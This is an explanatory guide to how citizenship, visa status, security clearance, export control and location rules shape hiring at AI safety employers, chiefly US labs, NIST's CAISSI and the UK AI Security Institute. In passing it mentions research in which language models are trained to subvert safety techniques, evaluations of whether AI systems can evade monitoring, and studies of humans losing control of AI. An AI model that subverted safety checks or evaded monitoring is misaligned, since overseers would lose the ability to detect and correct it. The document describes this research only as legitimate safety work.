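# Citizenship, visa and location constraints on choosing an AI safety employer

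## Which legal statuses decide who can take an AI safety job?

AI safety staff study, test, reduce or govern the risks of advanced AI. Some are researchers and engineers, and others work on policy or operations. They work for frontier labs, nonprofits, universities and governments. Besides skill, a candidate's nationality, immigration status and place of residence matter to all four types of employer, but the restrictions differ a great deal between them. For example, a Brazilian engineer may have a realistic route into a San Francisco lab but none into the US government office that tests that lab's models.

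Most of the rules behind such differences come from immigration, civil service, secrecy and export law. These rules change quickly, especially US immigration rules, and the account below describes them as of early December 2026.

### The four kinds of employer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work mostly on the company's own systems. One typical project listed in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a posting for a research job in San Francisco, is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and see how well they succeed. The same team assesses new models for worrying behaviour before release.

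Nonprofits work from outside the labs, though often with their cooperation. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do autonomously, studies whether they can evade monitoring and publishes risk assessments, according to its *Careers* page. It has also evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. RAND, a much larger research institute, does technical and policy analysis, much of it under contract to the US government.

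At universities, professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do safety research and usually publish their findings. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, studies how machines can learn what people want from them.

Governments employ safety staff to test models and write policy. The US testing centre is CAISSI, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST. Its small teams evaluate models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and companies submit their models voluntarily. On 30 September 2026, none of the teams was hiring. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI's researchers get access to several frontier models before the public does.

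### Citizens, permanent residents and visa holders

A citizen is a full legal member of a country and needs no permission to live or work there. US federal hiring rules treat "nationals", mainly people from American Samoa, the same as citizens.

Permanent residents remain citizens of another country but may live and work in the new one indefinitely. In the US they hold a green card, and in the UK they usually have indefinite leave to remain. They can change jobs without permission from the immigration authorities, so private employers can hire them much as they hire citizens.

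A visa holder can stay in the country for a limited time and a stated purpose, such as study or a particular job. A work visa normally ties its holder to the employer that applied for it, and a new employer has to submit its own application. The main US visa for skilled employees is the H-1B. For hiring purposes, someone who lives abroad and has no status yet belongs in the same group, because they would need a visa to work in the country.

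US law also protects refugees and people with asylum. Several of the rules below treat them like permanent residents.

### Five tests that employers and applicants confuse

A phrase like "must be eligible to work" in a job advertisement can cover up to five separate tests: citizenship, work authorisation, security clearance, export-control status and physical presence. Employers also confuse these tests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that civil rights investigators have found employers breaking discrimination law because they misunderstood export law.

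#### Citizenship

Governments are almost the only employers that ask about a candidate's citizenship. An archived 2013 help page from USAJOBS, the US federal jobs site, lists three legal barriers: an executive order that reserves the competitive civil service (the main body of career posts) for citizens and nationals, a spending law that restricts which non-citizens agencies may pay, and immigration law. An agency can be stricter, and CAISSI requires every employee to be a citizen. OPM, the federal personnel office, describes exceptions as rare cases in which no qualified citizen is available.

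The U.S. Department of Justice says private employers generally may not choose staff by citizenship or immigration status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This rule does not require them to sponsor anyone's visa.

A permanent resident may eventually meet a citizenship rule by naturalising, which means becoming a citizen by application, but a candidate can't get around the rule by spending money or hiring a lawyer.

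British rules are looser. UK AISI opens its technical jobs to almost all nationalities, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its other jobs follow civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with indefinite leave to remain, among others. A Nigerian policy analyst therefore meets the nationality rule as a Commonwealth citizen, but may still lack permission to work in Britain.

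#### Work authorisation

Work authorisation is legal permission to hold a job in a country. Immigration law requires every employer to hire only people who have it. Citizens and permanent residents have it automatically. Anyone else needs a visa that allows the job, which usually means visa sponsorship, where the employer applies to the government for permission to employ that named person.

Money and lawyers help most with work visas. Anthropic retains an immigration lawyer and promises to make every reasonable effort to get successful candidates a visa, but warns that it cannot sponsor every role or every person. The government allots most new H-1B visas by lottery, though universities and some nonprofits can apply outside it. In its job postings, METR (2026) offers to apply outside the lottery for technical staff. It would consider sponsoring non-technical staff only in exceptional cases,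 so a candidate's profession can matter as much as the choice of employer.

Work authorisation is also the test whose terms move fastest. Three months of 2026 give an idea of the pace:

- In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging employers $103,265 for each H-1B petition under the annual cap.
- In September the administration extended for a year an older $100,000 charge, aimed mainly at H-1B workers coming from abroad, although a court had blocked its enforcement since July. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports the administration's count of more than 700 petitions approved after employers had paid.
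- In October the government proposed that officials stop deferring to earlier approvals when a worker asks for an extension on unchanged facts. IANS's *US moves to end H-1B extension 'deference'* (2026) adds that a separate rule, already final, ended automatic renewal of work permits for the spouses of H-1B workers and some others.

Two of these measures first appeared as proposals, and the $100,000 charge was formally in force but blocked by a court order. An applicant needs to know what stage a rule has reached as well as what it would require.

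#### Security clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified material. In the US, *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995) sets the basic rules. It limits clearance to citizens, with narrow exceptions, and requires officials to resolve any doubt about a candidate in favour of national security. The order also covers contractors, so an employee of RAND or a frontier lab who needs classified information faces the same test as a civil servant.

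The order separates the decision to grant a clearance from the decision to hire. A citizen can be suitable for a government job and still fail to get a clearance, and many jobs don't require one. Job seekers normally can't get a clearance in advance, because agencies may request one only where they foresee a need for access to classified information.

Non-citizens can sometimes get access to classified information through a Limited Access Authorization, described in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances for contractors. The authorization covers a single programme or project, goes no higher than the Secret level and ends when the project does. The employer has to justify it, and under the executive order investigators must normally be able to examine the person's previous ten years.

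In Britain the equivalent process is called vetting. AISI tells applicants that the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level ten or more. Some AISI jobs require no vetting.

#### Export-control status

If a company in California shows certain controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" on its staff, US export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), that country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

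The term "foreign person" includes students, visiting scholars and researchers on work visas. It does not include citizens, green card holders, refugees or people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Universities are not exempt. The University of Pittsburgh warns its staff that a foreign student's participation in research on a controlled technology may raise the same issue.

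Export regulations limit what an employee may see, but the U.S. Department of Justice stresses that they contain no hiring requirements. If a foreign person needs access to controlled technology, the employer may have to apply to the government for a licence. Legal help and time can sometimes secure one, but the government can refuse.

Because this check is about status, the department advises employers to keep it separate from the work authorisation check. When proving work authorisation, new employees choose which of the accepted documents to show, and many of those documents do not reveal citizenship. An employer that demands a green card or a US passport at that point to settle both questions risks breaking the law.

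#### Physical presence

Employers decide for themselves how much of the work has to happen in a given place, and their terms vary:

- Anthropic expects all staff in an office at least a quarter of the time, more for some roles, and prefers Bay Area candidates for its alignment research job.
- METR has a fairly strong preference for technical staff who can come to Berkeley but does not rule out remote work. Operations staff must relocate.
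- CAISSI works in person in Washington or San Francisco, with other arrangements possible for some kinds of engagement.
- AISI combines home and office work, and staff can use government offices in several other British cities instead of London.

Most of these terms are not required by law, so a candidate can sometimes negotiate them. Money helps with a move, and METR offers relocation support. But a German researcher who agrees to move to Berkeley needs American work authorisation, so a preference about offices can create a visa problem.

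### How one person passes one test and fails another

US work authorisation and export control laws treat permanent residents like citizens, but treat most visa holders differently. Federal hiring and clearance rules distinguish citizens from nearly everyone else.

Any US lab can hire an Indian citizen with a green card to test AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities without a visa petition or export licence, unless the post requires a security clearance. CAISSI does very similar testing but cannot hire the same researcher, solely because of the citizenship rule.

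The bar has some exceptions within government. The Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists green card holders who are seeking citizenship among the people agencies may lawfully pay. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that some congressional staff jobs are open to green card holders. Few of these openings lead to the technical testing that this researcher wants to do.

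The table shows roughly how often a safety job with each kind of employer involves each test. The export-control column refers to US law. Individual jobs can differ.

| Employer | Citizenship | Work authorisation | Security clearance | Export-control status | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Rarely | Always; sponsorship for many roles | Some roles | Some roles | Most roles, at least part of the time |
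| Nonprofits | Rarely | Always; sponsorship mainly for technical roles | Some roles, chiefly at government contractors | Some roles | Most roles |
| Universities | Rarely | Always; sponsorship outside the H-1B lottery | Rarely | Some projects | Most roles |
| Governments: US | Almost always | Always; citizens have it already | Some roles | Rarely, since most staff are citizens | Almost always |
| Governments: UK | Non-technical roles, with wide exceptions | Always; sponsorship for technical roles | Some roles | Rarely | Most roles, part of the time |

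## Which US government and policy jobs can non-citizens hold?

Non-citizens can hold almost no permanent jobs in the US executive branch, some jobs in Congress and many in think tanks. Visiting positions at government laboratories are more open to them than permanent executive branch jobs but less open than think tank jobs. The executive branch is so closed because one rule restricts appointments to the career civil service and another restricts whom the government can pay.

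### The federal citizenship rule

Until 1976, the Civil Service Commission, then the federal personnel agency, barred non-citizens from the civil service under its own regulation. A group of permanent residents in San Francisco sued, and the US Supreme Court struck the regulation down in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976). The government had defended it partly on foreign-policy grounds, but the court held that foreign policy was not the commission's responsibility. The court left open whether the president could impose the same rule, and three months later President Gerald Ford imposed it in Executive Order 11935.

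The order's text is now part of the civil service regulations. Under *§ 7.3* (reproduced by CustomsMobile), only citizens and nationals can take a competitive examination or be appointed to the competitive service. OPM can make exceptions for temporary appointments, or in specific cases where the efficiency of the service requires it. A related regulation, *§ 5.338.101 Citizenship* (reproduced by FindLaw), extends the requirement to transfers, reinstatements and conversions, so a non-citizen with another kind of federal appointment can't normally convert it into a career post.

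Agencies also fill many posts through the "excepted service", which is outside the competitive service. The executive order does not cover these posts, but the pay restriction does. Congress includes this restriction in its annual spending laws, and it applies to employees who work in the continental United States. The version that the Library of Congress has applied lets agencies pay green card holders who are seeking citizenship. The White House (2026) proposed wording for the 2027 fiscal year that lists only citizens and people who owe allegiance to the United States, a phrase that covers nationals. That wording would stop agencies from paying green card holders unless the final law contains a separate exception for them.

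Even where the law allows an exception, getting one takes a lot of paperwork. At NIST's parent department, a manager who wants to hire a non-citizen must first show that no qualified citizen is available. The Department of Commerce (2023) asks for the vacancy announcement, an account of the recruitment effort, the other candidates' applications and the reasons for rejecting them. The department's head of human resources must then approve the request, and its security office must assess the risk, before OPM makes the final decision. A non-citizen hired this way holds the post outside the competitive service and can move to a competitive post only if no qualified citizen is available for that one either.

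The department also bars non-citizens from any position with significant management authority, and it defines management to include planning and policy formulation. A foreign machine learning specialist could in principle join the department this way to run tests, but not to write AI policy.

### Hiring at CAISSI

CAISSI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, says it requires citizenship for every job, so a green card is not enough and the exceptions above don't apply. It had no vacancies at the end of September 2026.

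When vacancies do appear, they can close quickly. In December 2025 the centre advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists an application period of less than four weeks and, again, a citizenship requirement.

CAISSI's main and careers pages give no headcount, so the best public clue to its size is its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the salaries in the December advertisement, that would pay roughly 50 to 80 people if the centre spent it on nothing else, so the real number is probably lower.

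The centre has also lost staff and leaders. The government hired one director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since. Raman immigrated from India, which illustrates that the rule is about current citizenship, not birthplace.

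### Routes into NIST without a federal job

In December 2025 the centre invited outside experts to work with it through guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations as well as federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. NIST as a whole has four main routes of this kind.

| Route | Who employs or funds the researcher | Open to non-citizens? |
|---|---|---|
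| Foreign guest researcher | A home institution, exchange programme or outside funder | Yes, with a NIST sponsor |
| NRC associateship | NIST | No |
| PREP | A partner university | Yes, with a suitable visa, but not for every project |
| Contractor | The contractor | Yes in principle, with a NIST sponsor |

A foreign guest researcher works with NIST staff on a shared project but stays on someone else's payroll. Applicants to NIST's *Foreign Guest Researcher Program* need suitable qualifications and have to find a NIST researcher willing to sponsor their work. NIST helps with the paperwork for a J-1 visa, the US visa for exchange visitors, and may add a living allowance. A non-citizen who wanted to work with CAISI would need to persuade someone on one of its small teams to sponsor them, which is probably harder than finding a host in a large physics laboratory.

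Only US citizens can hold NRC postdoctoral associateships at NIST, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *NRC Programs at National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The National Academies run the associateship programme with federal laboratories. CAISI's Applied Systems team takes part, with application rounds in February and August, even though it has no ordinary vacancies. According to NIST's *Postdoctoral Students (NRC Postdocs)*, applicants also need a PhD less than five years old, and NIST hires successful applicants into the excepted service for up to two years.

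Some other federal laboratories accept foreigners through the same programme. The National Academies' *Visa Options for International Research Associates/Fellows* (2025) describes associates as guests, not employees. They can therefore come on a J-1 visa, but H-1B holders cannot take part because their status depends on a job.

Foreign nationals are eligible for paid work in NIST's laboratories through the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP) if their visa allows it. The program is open to students, graduates and academics, and students must be enrolled full-time at a partner university. According to NIST's *PREP FAQs*, a partner university employs the participants, who also sign a guest researcher agreement with NIST. Some NIST projects require US citizenship, although most do not, according to Montgomery College's *MC-NIST-PREP Eligibility Requirements*. SURA, a university consortium,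 lists "U.S. Citizen Preferred" as the first qualification in *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, its advertisement for a job developing AI tests in Maryland.

The federal hiring rule does not apply to contractors' staff, because they are not civil servants, but non-citizens among them can still face other restrictions. According to NIST's *Visitor Centers*, foreign nationals who work at NIST under a contract or grant count as foreign guest researchers, and only a NIST employee can sponsor them. A non-citizen at a nonprofit that collaborates with CAISSI may be able to contribute from the nonprofit's offices instead, on whatever terms the two organisations agree.

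### NIST's 2026 limits on foreign researchers

The routes for visiting researchers became less secure in early 2026. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site, reported on 12 February that NIST was limiting foreign graduate students' and postdocs' stays to three years. They would get two-year access agreements with one possible extension, and NIST's acting director would have to approve each agreement personally. Before taking on a foreign researcher, a lab leader would also have to show that no qualified American was available.

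The deadlines for these reviews depended on nationality. Researchers from countries that NIST considered high risk, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, had to be reviewed by 31 March. The deadline was 30 September for those from "medium risk" countries and the end of the year for those from "low risk" countries, including G7 members. A government official estimated that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST were foreign guest researchers. Because a science doctorate often takes five years or more, a three-year cap would have prevented many foreign students from finishing theirs at NIST.

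Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that time already spent at NIST would count towards the cap. NIST scientists also understood the cap to cover green card holders, which would have treated permanent residents more harshly than most private employers are allowed to. A separate rule, which Boulder Reporting Lab dated to January, already restricted non-citizens' access to the laboratories outside working hours.

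NIST first responded publicly on 17 February, in a statement that Boulder Reporting Lab published. NIST called the changes a proposed update that it had not finalised, and said the new criteria were meant to ensure that the programme for foreign associates served its mission and minimised risk to the nation. But sources inside NIST told the site that managers were already revising agreements and had told some researchers to find new laboratories. Two days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST stop and explain itself. They asked for a briefing by 25 February and had heard nothing by the end of that day.

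On 6 March Burkhardt, the acting director, appeared to retreat. He told staff by email that NIST had no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab found that managers had dropped the 31 March deadline but had not restored the agreements they had already shortened. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. At a Senate hearing on 5 March, Raman, then the nominee for NIST director, promised access to "the best talent" with security safeguards but would not commit to keeping PREP.

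Both programmes have since continued to accept foreigners. NIST updated its PREP terms in May and its guest researcher terms in October, and neither set mentions a three-year cap. But Burkhardt wrote in the email that NIST was still reviewing its security protocols. A foreign student who plans a five-year project around access to NIST risks losing that access early, and should ask what would happen to the project in that case.

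### Security clearances

Naturalisation removes the citizenship barrier, but a new citizen's foreign ties still matter when a job requires a clearance. The executive order on clearances requires evidence of loyalty to the United States and of freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential coercion. The government limits clearances to citizens mainly because a foreign citizen normally owes allegiance to another state and a life spent abroad is harder to investigate.

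Officials judge individual cases under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, which took effect in 2017 and contains 13 guidelines. Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad. Officials ask whether anyone could use these ties to pressure or manipulate the applicant. They give great weight to the country and the closeness of the relationship, so a brother in the Chinese civil service is likely to worry them more than a retired aunt in Norway. Strong, long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour.

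Under Guideline C, on foreign preference, a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American. Hiding it can, as can failing to report a foreign passport when required, or using one to enter or leave the United States. Work for a foreign government may also count against the applicant if it conflicts with US interests. A naturalised researcher with parents in Delhi can therefore get a clearance, but should expect questions about those parents.

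Getting a security clearance takes months. Top Secret cases often take more than six months, and a case with many foreign contacts can take more than a year. Agencies sometimes grant interim access before the final decision.

AI evaluation jobs mainly require a clearance when the work draws on intelligence. NIST advertised for a cyber expert at the centre whose duties included comparing models' abilities with the methods of real attackers and briefing national security officials. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret plus access to specially protected intelligence). Job seekers normally can't get a clearance in advance, so the job was in effect open only to people who had recently done classified work.

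Much of the centre's other work is less restricted. NIST describes the national security evaluations that CAISI leads as unclassified, and the December 2025 advertisement for a research scientist mentions citizenship but not a security clearance. The job involved designing evaluations, testing how AI systems perform in real use and improving automated scoring.

### Congress, fellowships and think tanks

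Congressional staff help write AI bills and oversee the agencies that carry them out. They work outside the competitive service, so the 1976 executive order does not apply to them. The pay restriction still affects them, and the Library of Congress, which is also part of the legislative branch, follows it. Visa holders generally can't draw a congressional salary. According to 80,000 Hours, the congressional jobs open to green card holders are even harder to get without citizenship. If Congress enacts the White House's shorter list without an exception, green card holders could lose this route as well.

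Congressional committee staff tend to be more involved in drafting legislation than members' personal staff are. Staff on the intelligence and armed services committees often need security clearances, which require citizenship.

Fellowships place people in policy offices for a limited period, usually with a stipend, and the three best known in this field differ in where they place people:

- **AAAS.** The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists and engineers in federal agencies and Congress. It has long required US citizenship, but accepts people who hold a second nationality too.
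- **Horizon.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. An agency placement in practice calls for citizenship, while a think tank can host anyone with work authorisation.
- **TechCongress.** This programme places technologists in congressional offices and pays them itself, so the restriction on government salaries does not decide who is eligible.

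Horizon and TechCongress can change their terms between application rounds, so a non-citizen should ask either programme which immigration statuses it accepts before starting an application.

Think tanks give non-citizens the widest choice in US policy work. They are private employers, so the federal hiring and pay rules do not apply to them, and 80,000 Hours reports that many accept non-citizens. A junior researcher there can publish, meet people in Washington and build a record that later helps with a government application. The work can also influence policy, since officials and congressional staff often rely on outside experts. Non-citizens still need work authorisation, and a think tank with classified government contracts may need staff with security clearances for some projects.

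State government jobs are another possibility, since the federal citizenship rule does not cover them. In *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down New York's general ban on non-citizens in its competitive civil service. States can still reserve some policymaking posts for citizens. 80,000 Hours considers state jobs less competitive than federal ones and counts California and New York among the most useful states for AI policy.

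### The dispute over citizens-only hiring

The security argument for hiring only citizens is that government testers have access to sensitive information. CAISI's staff evaluate some models before release, look for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and work closely with intelligence agencies. A foreign government would value that information and could pressure one of its own citizens on the staff through family at home. Citizens-only hiring also makes it easier to move staff from unclassified to classified projects.

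The GAO, Congress's auditor, has found that NIST's collaboration with about 2,500 outside researchers a year may pose security risks. This only partly supports a citizenship rule, because the 2,500 include Americans and the GAO's concern was that NIST had not fully implemented federal requirements to disclose conflicts of interest. Such disclosures can reveal risky ties among citizens as well as foreigners.

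The opposing argument is that the government already struggles to find experts. NIST advertised the cleared cyber job under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, told a House committee weeks before the February dispute that there wasn't enough domestic or even international talent to fill jobs in quantum science. One source at NIST in Boulder said more than half of the graduate students and postdocs in their group were foreigners.

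Losing such people can also damage the work of those who stay. One American graduate student told Physics Today that an experiment a foreign colleague had built over years would go unused for many months. Another expected that even US citizens would become harder to recruit. Most of these accounts come from anonymous physicists who opposed the restrictions. They are good evidence of how a sudden departure harms a laboratory, but weaker evidence about AI testing, where CAISI has excluded non-citizens from the start of hiring.

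The White House has moved towards the expertise argument, at least in its stated policy. Its 2025 National Security Strategy described global talent as a threat to American workers. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reported in August that the new strategy promised to attract and retain foreign talent in science fields critical to national security, but CAISSI's citizenship requirement was still in place six weeks later.

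A government could also assess each candidate's risk individually. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends this for private US labs. The British government does something similar at AISI, where it opens technical jobs to almost all nationalities and vets the people whose work requires it. At CAISSI, the case for such a system is strongest in unclassified measurement research, because the clearance rules already protect classified work. It is weaker for tests of unreleased models, where even an unclassified result might help an attacker. Changing the citizenship rule would not add staff to CAISSI until the centre has jobs to fill.

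## Which other governments hire foreign nationals for AI safety work?

The British government hires foreigners to do much of the work that CAISI gives only to US citizens. The European Union's AI Office normally hires only citizens of EU countries. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia also have AI safety institutes. How open these are to foreigners depends largely on whether the staff work for a ministry or a research organisation.

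### The British nationality rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opens its technical jobs to almost all nationalities, but its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, which are stricter than AISI's short summary of them suggests. AISI describes itself as the world's largest team working on the risks of advanced AI, and it had about 200 staff according to its advertisement for a new director.

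The rules start from a ban. British law prohibits the civil service from employing "aliens", and the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* defines an alien as anyone who is not a British, Commonwealth or Irish citizen or a British protected person (a rare status left over from the empire). The main groups who can work in the civil service without being British are:

- **Commonwealth and Irish citizens**, who can hold any post that the government has not reserved for UK nationals. The Commonwealth includes India, Nigeria, Canada and Australia.
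- **Some Europeans**, mainly citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland who have status under the EU Settlement Scheme. The scheme protects people who were living in Britain by the end of 2020, and some of their relatives.
- **Some Turkish workers** and their families, who have rights under an older agreement between Turkey and the European Community.

Under these categories, a French policy analyst who moves to London in 2026 normally fails the test because they have no settlement scheme status, while a Canadian who arrives on the same day passes. Marriage to a British citizen doesn't by itself make someone eligible.

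Permanent residence appears to qualify only some foreign nationals for AISI jobs. AISI lists indefinite leave to remain as one way to meet the rules. But *National Security Vetting Manager* (2025), a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertisement for a non-technical job working mainly with AISI, accepts it only from people who were eligible for the EU Settlement Scheme by the end of 2020. In an answer to a parliamentary question published by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office likewise described a route for Commonwealth or European nationals with indefinite leave. An American with indefinite leave can take almost any private job in Britain but appears to fail the standard test for an AISI policy job, so it is worth checking with AISI before applying.

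A department can still hire someone who fails the test if it issues an "aliens' certificate" with the consent of the minister for the civil service. To issue one for a named person, the department must find either that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience. The certificate lasts five years and the department can renew it. If the employee becomes a British citizen, the appointment can become permanent.

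The second ground makes this exception wider than the one at NIST's parent department. A leading machine learning researcher could qualify for a British certificate even if a competent British candidate had applied. Certificates are the most likely legal basis for AISI's openness to foreign nationals in technical hiring, although its careers page does not mention them.

The nationality rules cover only civil servants, according to the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024). People who don't meet them can still work for AISI on a consulting contract or on secondment (on loan from another employer), provided they have permission to work in Britain and pass the government's basic checks.

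### Technical jobs that only British citizens can hold

Some UK civil service posts are "reserved" for UK nationals, including every post in the intelligence services. Ministers can reserve other posts that involve intelligence reports or information that could damage national security, if they decide the post requires special allegiance to the Crown. No certificate can open a reserved post to other nationals.

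UK government sources give different impressions of how common reserved posts are. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance puts about 75% of posts in the open category, which leaves a quarter reserved. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, describes reserved posts as now relatively few.

At least one technical post at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is open only to UK nationals, including those with a second citizenship. *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advertises for an engineer to build the systems that AISI's chemical and biological team uses to test AI models. The advertisement ends with AISI's standard paragraph encouraging people of any nationality to apply, but applicants should follow the terms of the specific job.

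The chemical and biological team has had such restrictions before. In an earlier advertisement, *Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted only people who could pass the highest level of vetting. It described this vetting as "largely restricted to UK nationals" and stated that the requirement overrode its general policy. AISI's newer advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, had a deadline in September 2026 and did not describe the post as reserved. On the application form, AISI asked whether candidates were citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These five countries share intelligence closely, so their citizens may have an advantage, but AISI did not explain how it would use the answers.

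AISI's cyber team is much more open to foreign nationals than its biology team. Its staff test how well AI models can hack and work autonomously, including before release, and work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* is open to people of any nationality and requires only the basic government check, though the team strongly prefers people who could pass the lowest level of vetting.

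### What each level of British vetting allows

Every civil servant and government contractor goes through the basic check, officially the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The three main levels of national security vetting above it are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). The table combines the government guide *National security vetting* with the residence periods on AISI's careers page and in its advertisements.

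| Level | What it allows | Main checks | UK residence AISI usually wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Official information, which covers most government work; Secret material only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
| CTC | Work near public figures at risk, at sensitive sites or with information useful to terrorists | The above, plus a questionnaire, full criminal record and MI5 records | 2 years or more |
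| SC | Regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | The above, plus credit and financial history | 2 or 5 years, depending on the job |
| DV | Regular access to Top Secret material | The above, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 5 to 10 years |

According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, the basic check takes weeks or less, while DV can take more than six months. The Home Office quotes a median of 35 calendar days for its own security clearance. A DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers subjects such as family, money, foreign travel and general political views.

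An employer has to sponsor an applicant's vetting, and the clearance belongs to the employer, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. But government policy is that employers should not expect applicants to hold a clearance already, except for urgent short-term work. AISI follows this policy and sponsors the people it hires, unlike NIST in its advertisement for a cyber expert.

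A conditional job offer is risky for someone moving from abroad. UK Security Vetting advises candidates not to leave their current job until the new employer confirms the clearance and a start date. If the government refuses a new recruit on security grounds, it has no legal duty to explain why. It can also grant clearance with restrictions to reduce a particular risk or conflict of interest, according to *SC*, its guidance pack for applicants.

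### How many years of residence vetting requires

AISI's careers page lists two years for CTC and SC and ten for DV, but its advertisements sometimes differ. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a March 2026 advertisement for researchers to study how humans could lose control of AI, lists two years for SC and about five for DV. Both recent chemical and biological advertisements list five years for SC and about ten for DV.

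UK residence requirements for Security Check (SC) clearance also vary between departments. The Department for Business and Trade has asked for three of the last five years. The Home Office normally asks for five years, as does the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for its vetting manager job.

The official guidance allows this variation. The government's guide to the vetting levels gives no residence periods. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level, and adds that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar. Officials decide case by case whether they have enough British records to check a person properly. A department can therefore ask for more than the published period for a sensitive job, or accept less from a candidate whose history it can check in other ways.

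The two DV figures also seem compatible, since ten years appears to be the history officials would like to examine and five the least some AISI teams will accept. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* specifies at least five of the last ten years in the UK, including one unbroken period of 12 months. A newcomer should plan on two years for CTC, two to five for SC and ten for DV, and not count on getting DV sooner. AISI's two-year figure for SC is below the Cabinet Office's range, so it is better to confirm it for a specific job.

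Long trips abroad can delay eligibility for security clearance. The UK science department asks vetting candidates to have lived in the UK continuously right before applying, although it encourages people who have spent more than six months abroad to apply anyway. A researcher who leaves London to spend a year at a Californian lab may need to discuss the absence with AISI before seeking clearance.

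Nationality also affects vetting, although Britain has no general equivalent of the American order that limits clearances to citizens. UK Security Vetting looks at candidates' nationality, time abroad and foreign connections, especially in countries Britain has difficult relations with. A Russian researcher will probably face more questions than a Canadian who has lived in London for as long.

The strictest conditions appear in work for Britain's security agencies. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a researcher to study how AI could improve cyberattacks. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV) and state their nationality at birth and town of birth. The institute warned that its partners' security rules could restrict eligibility based on birthplace, past nationalities or foreign connections. A British citizen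 born in Tehran could therefore be ineligible even after living in London for 20 years.

The Turing Institute is more flexible about where people have lived. For many of its defence jobs, it typically asks for five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country. A German who has always lived in Munich may meet this condition on arrival, but the nationality restrictions still apply.

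### What a new arrival can do at AISI

Suppose a Brazilian engineer with no British connections gets an offer from AISI's cyber team. Brazil is not in the Commonwealth, but the job is technical, so AISI can hire the engineer and sponsor a visa. Because the engineer has lived outside the UK for more than six months of the last three years, AISI must ask for extra evidence, such as references from Brazilian employers or a Brazilian police certificate.

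From the first day, the engineer can work with Official information. That allows a lot of safety research, including writing cyber tests, building simulated networks for AI agents to attack, and analysing the results. The cyber team's published terms don't require higher clearance for testing unreleased models, although AISI could require it for a particular project. The engineer can't regularly read Secret reports about real attackers, and would need written permission and supervision to see any Secret material.

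After two years in Britain, the engineer would usually be eligible for CTC, and for SC in teams that use AISI's shorter residence period. SC would allow regular work with Secret material, which could include comparing a model's hacking abilities with intelligence about hostile states. In teams that ask for five years, the engineer would have to wait three more. Some DV jobs might be possible after five years, and most would be after ten.

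The reserved engineering job in the chemical and biological team would remain closed throughout. Only British citizenship would change that.

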